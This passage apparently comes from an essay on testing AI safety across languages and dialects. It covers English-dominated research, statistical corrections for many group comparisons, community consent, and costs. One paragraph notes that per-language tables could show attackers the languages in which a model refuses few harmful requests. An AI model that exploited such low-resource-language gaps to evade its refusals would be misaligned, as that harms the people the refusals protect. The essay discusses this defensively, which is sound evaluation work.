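Languages other than English get little attention in safety research, as in system cards. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and removed the 28% that were not about safety. Among the remaining papers from 2024, 118 studied only English and 35 covered other languages. The difference had grown from 5 papers in 2020 to 83.

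Both kinds of research expanded quickly, and the share of papers that were only about English stayed at about 77% in 2023 and 2024. In the review, English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language, while Afrikaans appeared in a single paper that covered about 30 languages. About half of the English-only papers didn't mention that they had studied English.

Lucas and colleagues searched more widely and found that 189 of 207 studies (91.3%) were only or mainly about English. This figure is higher partly because it includes studies that covered other languages a little. Both teams could have missed relevant work, because Yong and colleagues looked only for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety", and Lucas and colleagues included only publications written in English.

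More detailed tests are appearing. Lucas and colleagues describe BLUFF, a 2026 benchmark that compares how well systems detect false and synthetic content in 58 low-resource languages and in English. They also cite a 2026 evaluation across 50 dialects of English, in which systems became substantially less accurate at detecting harmful content. Repeating such tests on each generation in a chain of models would show whether the gaps widen.

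### Too many groups

A table that reported three measures over four generations for each of the world's more than 7,000 languages would need about 85,000 figures, not counting dialects. Nobody could fill in a table that large, and few people would read it.

Researchers can choose perhaps 20 groups before they train generation 1, and publish the list with their reasons. The list could include the languages a developer advertises, some languages with a high share of synthetic training data, and at least one dialect alongside its prestige variety. Choosing groups after seeing the results would make it easy to leave out the groups with the worst results. Developers can also state, as Yong and colleagues suggest, that they have done no safety work in the languages they don't test. This is more useful to speakers of those languages than an average that seems to include them.

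### Noisy scores and false alarms

The worst score in a long list is often the lowest only by chance. If a model's true score is 80% in each of 40 languages and researchers ask 100 questions in each, the lowest result will be about 71% on average. Randomness in the model's training adds more noise. Lucas and colleagues cite a study in which predictions for 38% of statements targeting racialized groups conflicted when only the random seed changed.

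One answer is a pooled estimate, which moves an uncertain score towards the average of all groups. The weight on the group's own score is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is how much the true scores typically vary between groups and *s* is the standard error of this group's score. For a language that scores 60% on 100 questions, *s* is about 5 points. If τ is 6 points and the average is 80%, the weight is 0.59 and the pooled estimate is 68%.

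Pooling usually reduces error over all groups, but it is risky here. If the language really has fallen to 60%, the pooled estimate understates the loss by 8 points, and the effect is strongest for groups with the fewest questions. Researchers should therefore publish both the pooled estimate and the raw score. Where speakers can supply more questions, it is better to retest the worst-scoring groups on new ones, because a group that scored low by chance will usually score higher the second time.

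Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Comparing two generations on three measures for each of forty groups takes 120 tests. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be six false alarms on average. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.8%.

The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each result must then have a p-value (the probability of seeing at least so large a change by chance) below about 0.0004, which makes real losses in small groups hard to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

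pₖ ≤ (k / m) · q

where *k* is the rank, *m* is the number of comparisons and *q* is the share of false alarms that researchers will accept among the results they flag. They then flag that result and all those ranked above it.

With *m* = 120 and *q* = 5%, the limits for the first five results are about 0.0004, 0.0008, 0.0013, 0.0017 and 0.0021. If the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0010, 0.0015 and 0.0040, and every later p-value is also above its limit, the method flags four losses, while Bonferroni's correction flags two.

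For a safety benchmark, it may be better to keep the ordinary 5% limit and test again after each alarm. A second test with new questions would reduce the expected number of false alarms from six to 0.3. But if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real loss, only 64% of real losses will show up in both.

### Who belongs to a group, and who decides

People may disagree about where a dialect ends or what to call it, and some may not want a company to record their ethnicity. Automatic labels don't solve these problems, and the race classifier in the FairFace experiments was unreliable.

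A benchmark can report results by language variety without labelling users. Speakers write the test items and label each one with its variety, so the results table shows how a model handles that writing. If speakers disagree about a word or spelling, researchers can report results with and without the disputed items.

Lucas and colleagues want affected communities to help define what counts as harm, and warn that collecting more data from minority and indigenous languages can raise ethical problems without consent or a share of the benefits. Before testing, researchers could agree with a community organisation on what to call the group, how its material may be used and how to publish the results. If the community declines, the table can keep its row and note that it asked not to be included in the test. But no single organisation speaks for everyone, and one group's refusal shouldn't excuse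 a developer from testing the others.

Publishing results by language also creates a security risk, since attackers could learn from a table that a model refuses few harmful requests in Greenlandic. But they can already find this out with an ordinary translation tool. A developer could give the exact figures to outside auditors at once and publish them after a fixed delay, which would leave time to fix the problem without hiding it indefinitely.

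### The cost

Good test material in small languages is expensive, but a large developer can afford it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2024) produced about a million words of human-translated test data in eight African languages, or about 125,000 words per language. Together, these languages have more than 160 million speakers. At an assumed 10 cents a word, the translation would cost about $12,500 per language, or $100,000 in total. Original questions written and checked by speakers would cost more, but researchers can reuse the same reference set for every generation of models.

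If native speakers do the grading, they have to repeat it for each generation tested. In the invented table, Greenlandic has 250 items for each of three measures at four generations, or 3,000 answers. At two minutes each, grading them all would take 100 hours. Grading every answer at generations 0 and 5 but only a fifth of those at generations 1 and 3 would take 60 hours.
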